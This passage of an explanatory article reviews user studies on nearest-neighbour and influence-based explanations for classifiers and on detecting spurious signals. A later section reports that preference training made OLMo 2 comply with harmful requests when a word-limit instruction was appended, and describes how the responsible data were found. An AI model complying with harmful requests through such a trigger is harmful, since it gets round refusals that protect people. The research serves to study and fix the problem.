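|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

One of the ImageNet photographs showed a bee eater that the network had labelled a lorikeet. The neighbours were all lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so a careful viewer could reject the label without knowing either bird. The dog breeds looked much more alike. When the network confused a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the three neighbours looked nearly identical to the dog in the photograph, and most people took the resemblance as confirmation that the label was correct.

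Before each question, every participant, including those who saw only the confidence, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore measured what the nearest images add to random ones, and a comparison with no examples might have given a different result.

The result for dogs also depends on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how people would do on the original collection of unaltered dog photographs, where the network classifies about 71% of the images correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of those easy, correct predictions when they saw neighbours, up from 86.7% without them. Their estimated accuracy with neighbours was therefore 82.9%, the highest of any group and slightly above the 81.1% for a rule that accepts every prediction with a confidence of at least 50%. So the neighbours made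 people worse at catching errors about dogs but more accurate overall. That trade might be acceptable for identifying dog breeds, but probably not in a hospital if the errors were missed tumours.

When the network's confidence was near 50%, neighbours gave no advantage even on ImageNet. The researchers found that about 63% of the images that people shown neighbours misjudged in this range had debatable labels, so some of those judgments may have been right.

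Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. They call the difference significant, but a t-test on the averages and spreads they report gives a *p* of about 0.09, which is weak evidence. No expert judged predictions from the confidence alone. The experts who saw neighbours did about as well as members of the public who did (76.1%), so knowing how a neighbour search works doesn't seem to have helped much.

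### Marking the parts that match

A viewer who sees whole photographs has to guess which parts matter. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, drew boxes around the parts that matched. They built classifiers that predict by comparing an image with training images, so here the neighbours determine the prediction. The simplest takes the most common label among the 20 nearest images. Two others re-rank the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches, such as one bird's head with another's, and then take the most common label among the top-ranked ones. The display shows up to five training images from the predicted class and, for these two classifiers, marks the five best-matching pairs of patches.

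About 60 people judged each type of explanation on each of two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of 200 bird species. Another group judged predictions from ResNet-50, an ordinary network, without explanations. Half of the predictions were wrong. The table shows the results for birds, using the better of the two patch-matching classifiers. The acceptance rate for plain neighbours is derived from the other two figures in its row.

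| Explanation | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

As with the dogs, plain neighbours made people accept more predictions, both right and wrong. In one case, both kinds of classifier mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the mistake, and all three who saw the matching patches rejected it.

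Much of the improvement seems to come from the boxes. When people judged the same classifier with the same kind of neighbours but no boxes, they were right in only 65.7% of cases. The researchers suggest that people became more doubtful when a box marked background rather than the bird, which is a sensible reason to doubt a prediction.

Doubt also led people to reject more correct predictions. These classifiers are right on roughly 85% of bird photographs, so accepting every prediction would be right about 85% of the time. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the rates in the table, they would decide 82.6% of cases correctly with no explanation and 86.8% with plain neighbours. With matching patches, which were best for catching errors, they would decide only 81.1% correctly.

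On ImageNet, every group that saw neighbours did worse than the group with no explanation. The averages were 81.6% with no explanation, 75.8% with plain neighbours, and 77.2% and 78.9% with matching patches. But each group in this 2022 experiment judged a different classifier on different images, and the mistakes of ResNet-50, which the group with no explanation judged, may have been easier to see. The 2021 experiment, which these results seem to contradict, is better evidence about the effect of neighbours because everyone judged the same network. The comparison between plain neighbours and no explanation on birds calls for the same caution.

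Nguyen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a program accepted the most confident predictions automatically and people judged only the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points over the classifier alone. On bird images, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.8. Plain nearest neighbours had the worst result on both datasets.

### Showing the model's record on similar cases

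None of these displays showed whether the model had been right about the neighbours, which would have been useful to know. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used a display that did. Participants either used details such as age and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, or guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The display showed the two nearest training cases, whatever their class, with the true answer and the model's prediction for each.

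The 26 participants, 13 for each task, first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases again in a different order, with the model's prediction. For eight cases they also saw the two neighbours, and for the other eight a feature-based explanation, which scored how much each detail or word contributed to the prediction. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases. With neighbours, participants were right on 71% of cases in both tasks, better than both the model and their own results alone (61% and 60%). With feature-based explanations, they were right on 61% and 64%.

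Chen's results are detailed enough to separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. The table combines the two tasks.

| Participants' accuracy | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 44% |
| With feature-based explanations | 88% | 21% |
| With two neighbours | 88% | 44% |

When the model was right, participants did equally well with feature-based explanations and nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they relied on it far too much with feature-based explanations, but on average did not over-rely on it with neighbours. One participant said that the highlighted words in a biography made them "think less". With neighbours, participants could read the case first and form their own opinion.

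The average conceals a large difference, however, which depends on how the model had done on the two neighbours:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87 of 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 27 of 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | no such cases | 20 of 23 |

Two wrong neighbours never appeared beside a right prediction, and participants nearly always acted on this warning. But it appeared beside fewer than a third of the wrong predictions. On the other 55 wrong predictions, participants had been right 23 times when they decided alone, but were right only 14 times after seeing the prediction and the neighbours. In those cases they did over-rely on the model, much as people did with dogs and birds.

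Some participants learned something from the neighbours besides the model's record. One participant correctly overrode a prediction of "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of prestigious art venues as the biographies of two neighbours who were professors. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have given only 60% to 63% accuracy, so participants must have combined them with their own judgement.

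Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Participants did better with neighbours than alone, and the improvement was statistically significant for biographies (*p* = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (*p* = 0.07). They always decided alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nearly three-quarters of them used machine learning often or considered themselves experts, and they had to explain their thinking aloud, which probably made them more careful than ordinary users.

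The warning would also be much rarer with a large neural network, because these networks get nearly all of their training examples right. A developer would have to take the neighbours from held-out data instead.

### Neighbours that make an error look more reasonable

People who can read numbers already know what a 6 looks like, so neighbours can teach them little about that, but they may still change how people feel about a mistake. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested this in *Play MNIST For Me!* with errors like the misread 6. Participants rated how correct each classification was, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One group saw the three nearest training images, and the other saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

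In the first experiment, with 165 participants, the average rating for wrong classifications was 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the second, with 184 participants, it was 1.40 with neighbours and 1.24 without. Both differences were statistically significant. Neighbours had no reliable effect on ratings of correct classifications, which averaged about 4.7 in the first experiment with or without them.

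Ford and colleagues think people were more lenient because the neighbours showed a program working consistently from badly labelled data. This is a reasonable explanation for the misread 6, and it means the higher rating isn't clearly a mistake by the participants, since they had seen a real reason for the program's error. The higher rating also doesn't show that they would have accepted the classification. All four averages are well on the side of disagreement, and a difference of 0.2 could arise if one person in five moved from "disagree strongly" to the next point on the scale.

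Showing neighbours had no effect on trust in either experiment, but the number of errors people saw did. In the first experiment, participants trusted the program much less when 30% of its classifications were wrong than when 3% were. Here, at least, persuasive explanations of individual errors didn't make people overlook a high error rate.

### Unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with ordinary digits and with Kannada digits, which the participants couldn't read. The 96 English speakers first saw an average image of every digit with its name. They then rated 42 classifications, each shown with three neighbours. Of these classifications, 43% were wrong.

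Excluding neutral ratings, participants recognised 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% of those on Kannada digits. They accepted almost all the correct classifications of ordinary digits and 90% of those of Kannada digits. The average rating for a wrong Kannada classification was 3.15, slightly towards agreement.

Participants didn't seem to notice how little the neighbours were helping. They caught far fewer of the errors on Kannada digits than on ordinary digits, yet rated the neighbours for the Kannada errors slightly more helpful (3.71 against 3.49). They spent about 15 seconds on each item and trusted the two systems equally. This is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation was useful. In Johnson's study of slices, a good fit between description and pictures was just as poor a guide.

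This study shows that unfamiliar errors are hard to catch even with neighbours. It doesn't show whether neighbours made them harder or easier to catch, because every participant saw neighbours. Separating the effect of the neighbours from the difficulty of reading Kannada would require a group that saw only the digit and the classification.

Showing people more typical examples helped a little. In 2025, Ford and Keane compared ordinary neighbours with Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, which shows typical members of the predicted class. They split 98 people into two groups, one for each kind of example, and gave each person 36 Kannada classifications to judge, half of them wrong. People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the classifications correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw ordinary neighbours. The typical-example group also rated wrong classifications as less correct (2.49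 against 2.83), while both groups rated correct classifications almost the same.

The gain of five percentage points is about two more correct judgements in 36, which is modest but useful, and it didn't come from people rejecting all predictions more often. People who saw typical examples were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7, perhaps partly because the same typical examples can come up repeatedly. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ reliably between the groups. Every group again saw examples, so the experiment shows that typical images are better than the nearest ones for this task, but not whether they are better than no examples.

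*CoProNN* (2024), which searches for neighbours among images of named concepts, reports an even smaller difference: 8.24 correct answers out of ten against 8.05, or about one extra correct answer for every five people.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the neighbours with. The most favourable results come from comparisons with heatmaps and feature scores, which often did not help people. Among the experiments that had a group without explanations, plain neighbours helped people detect more ordinary errors only in the 2021 experiment with ImageNet photographs, by 2.5 percentage points. People detected fewer errors with neighbours for dogs and probably for birds, and Chen's participants caught about as many of the model's errors with neighbours as they had alone. Neighbours more consistently led people to accept more correct predictions.

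The experiments also differed in how much people knew, what they had to decide, and whether a neighbour's label could count against the prediction:

| Task | Viewers' own knowledge | Question | Could a neighbour's label contradict the prediction? | Effect on judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (2021) | Good | Right or wrong? | No | Slightly better |
| Dog breeds | Poor | Right or wrong? | No | Worse |
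| Birds, plain neighbours | Poor | Right or wrong? | No | Probably worse |
| Incomes and biographies | Moderate | What is the answer? | Yes | Better than with feature scores, same as alone |
| Ordinary digits | Excellent | How correct is it? | Not for errors like the misread 6 | Errors look slightly less wrong |

When all the neighbours come from the predicted class, a viewer can catch an error only by seeing that the query doesn't match them. People can spot a bee eater among lorikeets because the differences are large and they already know how to compare birds by colour. They can't tell two similar dog breeds apart this way because they don't know which small differences separate the breeds and which are normal variation within one. The nearest images also look most like the query, so they are the least likely to reveal a difference. This would explain why typical examples worked better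 than the nearest ones for Kannada, and why boxes around the matching parts helped with birds.

Chen's neighbours could contradict the prediction even if the viewer knew nothing about the subject. Someone who has no idea what a dental technician earns can still see that the model was wrong about two similar people. This fits the earlier argument for showing neighbours of every class with their labels and the model's predictions. But Chen also used tables and text instead of photographs, and the participants were much more expert. None of these experiments varied only the filter, so the explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would show people the same wrong predictions with neighbours from the predicted class and with neighbours from any class, and would include a group that saw no neighbours.

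The digit experiments measured something different from the others. Their rating scale mixes whether participants find an error understandable with whether they accept it, though someone can understand an error and still reject it. Participants recognise most errors on ordinary digits at a glance, so neighbours can do little to improve detection but can do more to make an error seem excusable. With dogs or Kannada, resemblance between the query and its neighbours can determine whether a person accepts the error.

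These differences could also help explain other contradictory findings. Chen and colleagues found that examples were better than feature-based explanations at helping people decide when to rely on a model, but they mention an experiment by Wang and Yin that found the opposite. There is no reason to expect the two studies to agree without knowing which cases the examples showed, what labels they had, and how well the participants knew the subject.

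### Can language models stand in for participants?

The people in these experiments judged image networks such as ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, small digit classifiers and random forests, all old or simple by current standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to spot, so the results may not carry over. Repeating every experiment for each new model would be slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, therefore asked whether language models could replace human participants.

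The researchers repeated adapted versions of five user studies with 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. In their version of Chen's experiment, each language model saw five solved cases in place of the practice round, then answered sets of 16 cases under three conditions: alone, with the random forest's prediction and feature scores, and with the forest's prediction and two neighbours. They ranked the conditions by the language model's accuracy and computed the rank correlation with the order in the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

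On the income task, all 14 correlations were positive, and for eight models the whole 95% interval was above zero. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine had a correlation of 0.5. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the six possible orders of three conditions without ties have a correlation of 0.5 or more. A model that ranked the conditions at random would therefore score at least 0.5 half the time.

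The human order is uncertain. Chen's 13 participants in the income task averaged 71.1% with neighbours, 61.1% alone and 60.6% with feature scores. The last two are nearly equal, so a language model's ranking that swaps them is still close to the human result. A ranking that puts working alone above neighbours contradicts the main finding, but it has the same rank correlation with the human order, 0.5.

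On the biography task, the language models standing in for users were so accurate without help that the neighbours could improve their accuracy very little, and Kenny and colleagues moved the results to an appendix. The same problem is likely wherever the stand-in is better at the task than the intended user. For example, testing a model that already distinguishes a mountain dog from a Gordon setter doesn't show how three similar pictures would affect a person unable to tell the breeds apart.

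The comparison also used overall accuracy, which can hide over-reliance. If an explanation makes people accept more right predictions and more wrong ones, their overall accuracy may not change. To study over-reliance, researchers would have to compare how often people and language models accept the same wrong predictions.

Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user testing, not replace it. A team with ten possible displays could use language models to choose two or three for a trial with people, preferably on a task the language models can't already do well alone.

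## Can examples reveal a fault nobody suspects?

An engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. It does well on held-out data, but it relies on a small hospital tag in the corner of some images, because tagged X-rays in the training data nearly always showed arthritis. The engineer, who doesn't know this, picks an ordinary X-ray without a tag, retrieves the most closely related training images, and sees knees in much the same condition. A tagged X-ray would have brought up other tagged ones, but the engineer had no reason to choose one, and might have looked only at the knees even if they had.

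The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Some spurious signals are much harder to see. In 2019 Marcus Badgeley and colleagues found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

Sorting by loss probably wouldn't help the engineer either. If the held-out data come from the same hospitals, the tag predicts arthritis there too, so tagged X-rays have a low loss. At a hospital that doesn't use tags, the network would miss more arthritis, and the X-rays with missed arthritis would move to the top of the list. But they share a missing tag, which is very hard to notice in a page of knee X-rays.

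### Faults planted on purpose

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal spurious signals to people who don't already suspect them. They planted the signals themselves so they would know which networks were faulty. They used hand X-rays from five stages of development, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In one case, they added the tag to every training X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class and to no others.

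They then measured how strongly each network relied on the signal:

spurious score = probability that the network predicts the signal's class after someone adds the signal, given that it predicted another class before

Suppose a network puts 200 untagged images of hands in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the network's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. The faulty networks were therefore extreme cases, which should have made them easier to catch. Anyone who suspects the tag can easily test for it by adding it to some images and counting how many predictions change.

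One kind of explanation used an influence function to rank the training images for a test image. The known-signal measure uses test images that contain the signal, which an engineer who suspected the signal would choose. The cause-for-concern measure uses test images without the signal and compares a faulty network's explanations with a normal network's. If the explanations are alike, they give an engineer who doesn't know about the signal no reason to suspect a fault.

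For the rankings, the researchers measured the share of top training images that came from the test image's true class. On images without the signal, this share did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. That is weaker than showing that the lists looked the same, because the share depends only on the images' classes and not on anything else in them.

For images with the signal, more of a faulty network's top-ranked images also contained it. This was true of all three signals, including a blurred background, which a viewer could easily overlook. The share of top-ranked images from the same class also rose, because every training image with the signal belonged to one class. This made the faulty network's lists look unusually consistent, so an engineer who judged them by class alone would have trusted that network more than a normal one.

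Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the choice of test image is critical. Even a tagged image can be a poor choice. If every young child's X-ray has a tag, a network that ignores the tag would still rank tagged X-rays highest for a young child, because they show children of the same age. A better test is to add the tag to a teenager's X-ray. If the top-ranked images change from untagged teenagers to tagged young children, the network is responding to the tag.

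Earlier experiments had looked more promising because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and others planted a background in some of the training images, then ranked the training images by influence for each of 50 test images with the same background. On average, 91% of the 86 top-ranked training images also had that background. This is a good way to confirm a suspicion, but someone who didn't suspect the background might never have chosen those test images.

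### Lower trust in good and bad models alike

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that classified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

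| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Training images ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influence rankings, the median rating was 3 for both normal and faulty models, with or without a warning. Participants without a warning gave both kinds of model a 4 when they saw only predictions, so the training images made them more cautious. The drop was statistically significant for both normal and faulty models, but it was the same size for each.

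Lower trust is useful only if reviewers lose more trust in faulty models than in good ones. Suppose a hospital is considering ten models, two of them faulty, and the examples lead its reviewers to reject half of the good models and half of the faulty ones. They keep four good models and one faulty one, so one in five is still faulty.

The other two explanations did a little better. With them, the median was one point lower for faulty models than for normal ones, but only the concept scores, combined with a warning, led people to reject the faulty model. These scores measure how much a class depends on a concept someone has chosen to test, so they too require someone to suspect the fault first. Heatmaps also often highlighted the signal in normal networks, which would be a false alarm.

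The study reported medians on a five-point scale, which can hide small differences. Its influence scores came from a simpler model that imitated the network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The study also didn't test plain nearest neighbours, which might show a tag more clearly, because a network that relies on tags should give tagged images similar embeddings. But the engineer would still have to start from a tagged image and notice why the neighbours matched.

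### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An engineer with versions of a model from before and after a stage of training can look for changes between them without first specifying what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions.

The study concerned a training stage called direct preference optimisation. Each training item consists of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the model favour the accepted response. OLMo 2's developers generated the 378,341 items automatically. They drew responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring response became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

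The search works like this:

1. Take a random sample of prompts from real users, and collect a response to each from the versions before and after preference training.
2. Feed both responses through the earlier version and average its internal activations over each response. Subtract the average for the old response from the average for the new one. The difference represents how the behaviour changed.
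3. Do the same for a random sample of training items, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one. This difference represents what the item teaches.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every behaviour change and every training item, and arrange the results in a grid.
5. Reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other, and look for blocks of high or low similarity.
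6. Read the prompts, responses and training items in each block, and work out what they have in common.

If **a** stands for the averaged activations, each entry in the grid is

similarity = cos(**a**(new) − **a**(old), **a**(accepted) − **a**(rejected))

This is a nearest-neighbour search that compares changes instead of inputs. It can match a prompt about one subject with a training item about another if their pairs of responses differ in similar ways.

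Xiao and Aranguri used 350 prompts and 350 training items. One block contained responses with more bold text, and another contained longer replies to greetings. When they checked both patterns on separate prompts, the later version of the model used about six times as many bold markers, and its replies to greetings averaged about 34 tokens instead of 20.

A third block contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later version fulfilled. In the matching training items, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Some requests in this block ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". For example, both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but with the word limit added, the later version complied in 95% of its responses. Over 120 prompts of this kind,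 the later version complied 7.63% of the time on average, compared with almost zero before preference training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to do this.

### Testing the suspected data

To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the change over 150 prompts that triggered it and ranked all training items by similarity to that average. They removed the top items and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. In other runs, they kept these items but switched the labels, so that training favoured the refusal. They compared their ranking with random choice, a gradient method, and a ranking by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one, as graded by a language model. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

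| How they chose the items | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 4.96 |
| Change in activations | 5.13 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity grades | 3.48 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 items that matched the change most closely, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Switching the items' labels instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. The researchers retrained the model each time, so this is strong evidence that the items contributed to the behaviour.

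However, choosing the right items accounts for only part of the 78% reduction, because switching 30,000 random ones also reduced harmful responses by 35%. Random switching probably weakens all the effects of preference training, good and bad. Switching either the chosen or the random items also lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing items didn't lower the mathematics score, and removing random ones reduced harmful responses by only 13%, so the 63% reduction from removing the chosen items is more convincing evidence that the choice mattered.

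The method also wasn't the best for finding a small number of responsible items, since the gradient and toxicity rankings both worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000. But unlike the toxicity ranking, the grid didn't require anyone to know that harmful content was the problem.

### What people still had to notice

The researchers had to read the blocks in the grid to name them, and to decide that compliance with harmful requests mattered more than bold text. They also needed human observation to find the trigger. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, explains in a later account of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, that the team first found the behaviour through prompts in a very specific format in a public collection of conversations. Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found it again. The grid did show a general increase in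 harmful compliance, which is useful, but it mixed prompts that had a formatting instruction with prompts that didn't.

The top-ranked training items don't reveal the trigger either. The first five include a crude trading card about a real American football player, sexual stories about fictional characters, and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each case the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Someone who read only these would correctly conclude that the data favoured compliance, but would have no particular reason to test word limits.

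Xiao and Aranguri found another block of harmful requests when they applied the method to OLMo 3, this time involving role-play. They ran the block's prompts 50 times on each version of the model, and harmful responses rose from 39.3% before preference training to 70.0% after. But because these prompts came from the block, they may exaggerate the change, just as a slice made up of errors exaggerates a weakness. New role-play prompts would give a fairer estimate.

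Follow-up work on OLMo 3's preference data found a behaviour that hardly anyone would have thought to test. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, describes a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made the model more willing to write such stories. The underlying research, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), predicts behaviour changes from the preference data before training. In an experiment with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from its better method accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9).

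*Hodoscope* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. It looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in another. Many of these actions reflect legitimate differences in strategy, so people have to decide which are misbehaviour. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both groups share. If the engineer's arthritis network and its previous version both relied on the tag, comparing them would not show this.

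Training data may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as a warning. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), checks of the data by keyword and by meaning predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 0% of the time, but its rate reached 63.4% after training. The paper's own method predicted 23.2%, which was far too low but would have raised concern. A person might notice more than a keyword search, but the result is a reason not to treat harmless-looking examples as proof that the data is harmless.

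### When filtering does little

OLMo 2's harmful compliance may have been unusually easy to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours from a model trained on 25,000 examples in a small-scale imitation of OLMo 3's supervised training. They ranked the examples with several methods, including gradients, activations and a language model's judgement, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

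For most behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, no method did better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the top 10% of any ranking didn't reduce the behaviour. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce how often the model used bold text either. Training on coding problems alone still produced, to some extent, every behaviour except refusal.

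Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these behaviours as part of a general assistant style, which almost any supervised training would bring out. So even if a grid brings up a real change in behaviour, the matching examples may not be its cause. Refusal was the main behaviour Rosser and Lee could change by filtering examples, and OLMo 2's harmful compliance was a loss of refusal. Filtering also worked when they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A language model picked out 97% of the bad advice, and removing what it picked lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

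### How many cases does a search need?

A search can't reveal a failure that never occurs in the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction *f* of cases, and the engineer draws *n* cases at random, then

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| How common the failure is | 350 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 63% | over 99% |
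| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 63% |

An engineer who checks 1,000 random cases has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that happens once in 10,000. For a 95% chance, the engineer needs to check about three times the average number of cases between failures, or about 30,000 for the rarer one.

One failure among 1,000 cases is also easy to dismiss as an accident. Suppose a person needs to see five similar failures before recognising a pattern. If the failure happens on average once in 1,000 cases, the chance of at least five in a sample of 1,000 is 0.4%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 9,200 cases, and a person or a program still has to group the failures together.

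Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. OLMo 2 gave harmful responses to the prompts with formatting instructions only 7.63% of the time on average. If one request in 1,000 had this form, a harmful response would occur about once in 13,000 requests. An engineer who collected one response to each of 1,000 random requests would have a 7% chance of seeing a harmful one.

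An engineer can improve the odds of finding an unsuspected fault by sampling evenly across groups already recorded in the data, such as hospitals or scanners. Suppose the X-rays come from 20 hospitals, and the only one that tags its X-rays supplies one image in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include one tagged X-ray on average. A sample of 50 from each hospital would include 50, and the engineer would see them together.
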